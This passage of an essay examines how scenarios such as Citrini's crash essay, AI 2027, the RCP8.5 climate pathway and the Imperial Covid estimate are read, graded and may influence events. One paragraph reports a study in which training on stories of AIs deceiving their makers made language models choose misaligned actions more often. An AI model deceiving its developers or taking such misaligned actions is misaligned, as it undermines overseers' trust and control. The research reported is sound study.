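| Workers' share of national income below 50% in any quarter | No |
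| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | Yes, in 2009 |

So traders are pricing any severe slump of roughly this shape, including one that starts with a war or with AI companies going bankrupt because nobody wants their products. The contract can also exclude parts of the scenario it was based on. In Citrini's scenario, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 in October 2026 and then falls 38%, to about 4,960. The index stood at about 6,900 when trading opened, so the contract's stock-market condition requires a fall to roughly 4,850. Citrini's crash ends slightly above that level, so the scenario would have to qualify on other conditions.

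Kalshi reported in March that the price had risen from about one in ten to over 30%, and commented that the threat was "more plausible than some may think". The essay gives no probability, but it now had one attached to it, for a somewhat different event. The price then barely moved, and Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) recorded a last trade at 29% on 14 June. Only $876 had been traded in the previous day, so the price may respond slowly to news.

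Since then, one condition appears to have been met. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of US income. If the contract's five conditions were independent and each had a 15% chance, at least three would occur about 3% of the time. With one already met, only two of the other four are needed, and the chance rises to 11%. The real conditions aren't independent, since a slump tends to bring several at once, but meeting the easiest one early still makes it more likely that three will be met.

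A fall in workers' share of income is weak evidence that the crisis is coming, because it is an early part of Citrini's mechanism but also happens in an ordinary profit boom. In early November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) reported that traders saw almost no chance of a recession that year.

Anyone looking for signs of the story can find better ones than that. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reported that the chance of the index passing 8,000 during the year fell from 72% on 13 October to 6% by 20 November as investors sold AI shares. The October peak looks very similar to Citrini's, but the month is a detail filled in for the story, and a sell-off in AI companies is nearly the opposite of the story's opening, in which AI succeeds and other businesses suffer.

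### The year in the title

The AI Futures Project had a different problem, because it did intend *AI 2027* as a prediction. Many readers thought the title gave the date its authors expected, or were even sure of. 2027 was the year Kokotajlo considered most likely (his mode), not his median.

When the authors said in November 2025 that their dates were now around 2030, they seemed to be retreating from a firm prophecy. They added a note to the scenario's foreword that month to stress their uncertainty, but the next round of headlines still treated it as a prediction. Inc ran "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", which also gets the plot wrong, since people die in 2030 and only in one of the two endings.

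In a January 2026 post, AI Futures Project sorted the errors into three kinds. Some newspapers had implied that the authors were confident about 2027, and some had subtracted a most likely year from a median. Several had also attributed the default date on the group's new forecasting website to Kokotajlo, when it came from Lifland's settings. Lifland expected AI to arrive about four years later than Kokotajlo did, so this last error made the supposed retreat look larger.

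The post concedes that the second error was "tricky", because the group hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year prominently. The group also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. I think this divides the blame correctly, except that the title deserves more. Everyone who hears of a scenario learns the number in its title, including people who never read the caveats inside. A title without a date would have drawn somewhat less publicity but prevented most of the confusion.

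### Business as usual

Climate researchers had the same trouble for about a decade with a pathway called RCP8.5. It is one of four they chose so that they could run different climate models on the same futures. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. Its creators assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. That put it at around the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy.

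Many later studies nevertheless called the scenario "business as usual". The phrase was defensible if it meant only that governments do nothing about the climate, but most readers take it to mean what will happen if things go on as they are. Scientists who study crops or floods often had little reason to look into the scenario's energy assumptions, and strong warming made the effects they were studying easier to detect.

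In a 2020 comment in Nature, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called it misleading to present RCP8.5, a worst-case emissions pathway, as the expected outcome. They pointed out that reaching it generally requires a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. Policies already in place suggested about 3°C of warming, whereas the pathway leads to nearly 5°C. They worried that treating the worst case as the expected one would make people think the problem hopeless and lead to poor planning. They wanted researchers to keep using the pathway but label it as an unlikely worst case.

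Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's, and argued that it remained the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the scenario's.

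The 1% agreement over fifteen years is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways start close together and separate mainly in later decades. The defenders have a better argument about risk. Warming could be worse than expected for a given amount of emissions, for instance if thawing soils release more carbon, and someone designing a sea wall should know what a very bad case looks like. But that is a reason to study an unlikely future, and it still holds if the scenario is labeled unlikely.

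### Can a scenario help cause what it describes?

Misreading a scenario as a prediction can confuse readers, but some critics of *AI 2027* make the more serious charge that such a story can help bring about the events it describes. When the scenario came out, the researcher Saffron Huang argued that it made frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and obscured its assumptions and the points where people could intervene. Jessica Dai, a computer scientist, has similarly objected that such stories hide human choices. If officials come to see a race with China as inevitable, they will prepare to win it, and China will respond.

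The plot of *AI 2027* partly answers this. Its main turning point is a vote by a handful of people, and the website lets the reader choose the outcome. But the vote comes in October 2027, when Congress has passed no serious regulation and OpenBrain has already automated its own research. *AI 2027* presents both as background, although they result from people's decisions, so a reader could easily conclude that nothing before the vote could have gone differently.

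Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the government might pause AI if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee in the story faces the same dilemma. The interview shows that someone can read a warning about racing and still have the same reasons for racing. It can't show that Vance got the idea from the story, because many people in Washington already thought the same thing.

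Kokotajlo defended *AI 2040* by saying that policymakers already think in terms of a race, and that defence applies here too. His wider view of prediction offers another answer, because he distrusts fiction that changes the likely course of events to encourage better behaviour. He hoped other people would write rival scenarios, which would have made any single path look less inevitable, but few did.

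Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects that forecasts of this sort are advocacy presented as evidence. The forecasters certainly want governments to act, and their timelines model looked more like measurement than it was. But wanting action doesn't make a forecast wrong. A useful check is whether forecasters publish results that weaken their case, and these forecasters have a decent record of doing so. They announced longer timelines several times in 2025, even though this made their warning sound less urgent and drew mocking headlines.

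Predictions about AI can fulfil themselves in a way that earlier prophecies couldn't, because language models learn from text on the internet. That text includes stories in which AIs deceive their makers, and models might learn from them that AIs behave this way. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these effects but did not remove them.

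This makes the worry reasonable, though the researchers added a great many documents, more than *AI 2027* and everything people have written about it. The problem is fairly easy to address. Companies can filter such stories out of their training data or add better examples, and authors can help by marking their pages so that filters find them. Keeping the stories from human readers would have much greater drawbacks.

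The most believable way for Citrini's essay to help bring about its own scenario is through credit. If lenders who have read it refuse to renew loans to software companies, some sound companies will default, and other lenders will take the defaults as confirmation. But Blue Owl, a large lender to such companies, had restricted withdrawals the week before the essay appeared, so the fear already existed. A one-day fall of 1% is also far short of such a spiral.

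### When a warning works

A scenario can also help prevent what it describes, as people who write warnings usually hope. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody acted to stop it. The government ordered a lockdown a week later. Far fewer people died in the first wave, and some critics called the estimate a failed prediction, although it described only what would happen if nobody acted.

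Grading *AI 2027* as a prediction could misjudge it, because the scenario may influence the events it describes. Suppose an American AI company reads the scenario's account of China stealing the Agent-2 model, spends heavily on security and stops a real attempt. A grader who only checks whether China stole a model will mark the scenario wrong, even though it helped prevent the theft. The scenario could also get too much credit. If it persuades two governments to race, its prediction of a race will come true, but that will be evidence of its influence rather than of the understanding behind it.

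Forecasters who publish a single probability can in principle allow for how readers will react. Suppose the chance of a theft is 60% without any warning, and every 10 points in a published forecast lead companies to add enough security to cut that chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 60% brings the true chance down to 30% and will look like an alarmist. One who publishes 40% brings it down to 40%, the only figure that is still accurate once people have read it. But the 60% forecast, though less accurate, prevents more thefts. An author who cares mostly about prevention therefore has a reason to exaggerate, which is Recht's worry in its simplest form, but companies will eventually stop listening to an author who does it often.

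Authors can protect a warning from unfair grading by stating its conditions in advance. They might write that the chance of a theft by the end of 2027 is 40% if security stays as it is and 10% if companies adopt a named set of measures. The grader then first checks which condition held. This also makes it harder to claim, when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that the warning must have prevented it. An author who makes that claim should be able to point to a decision, such as a security budget approved after the scenario came out, and to someone involved who says the scenario was a reason for it.
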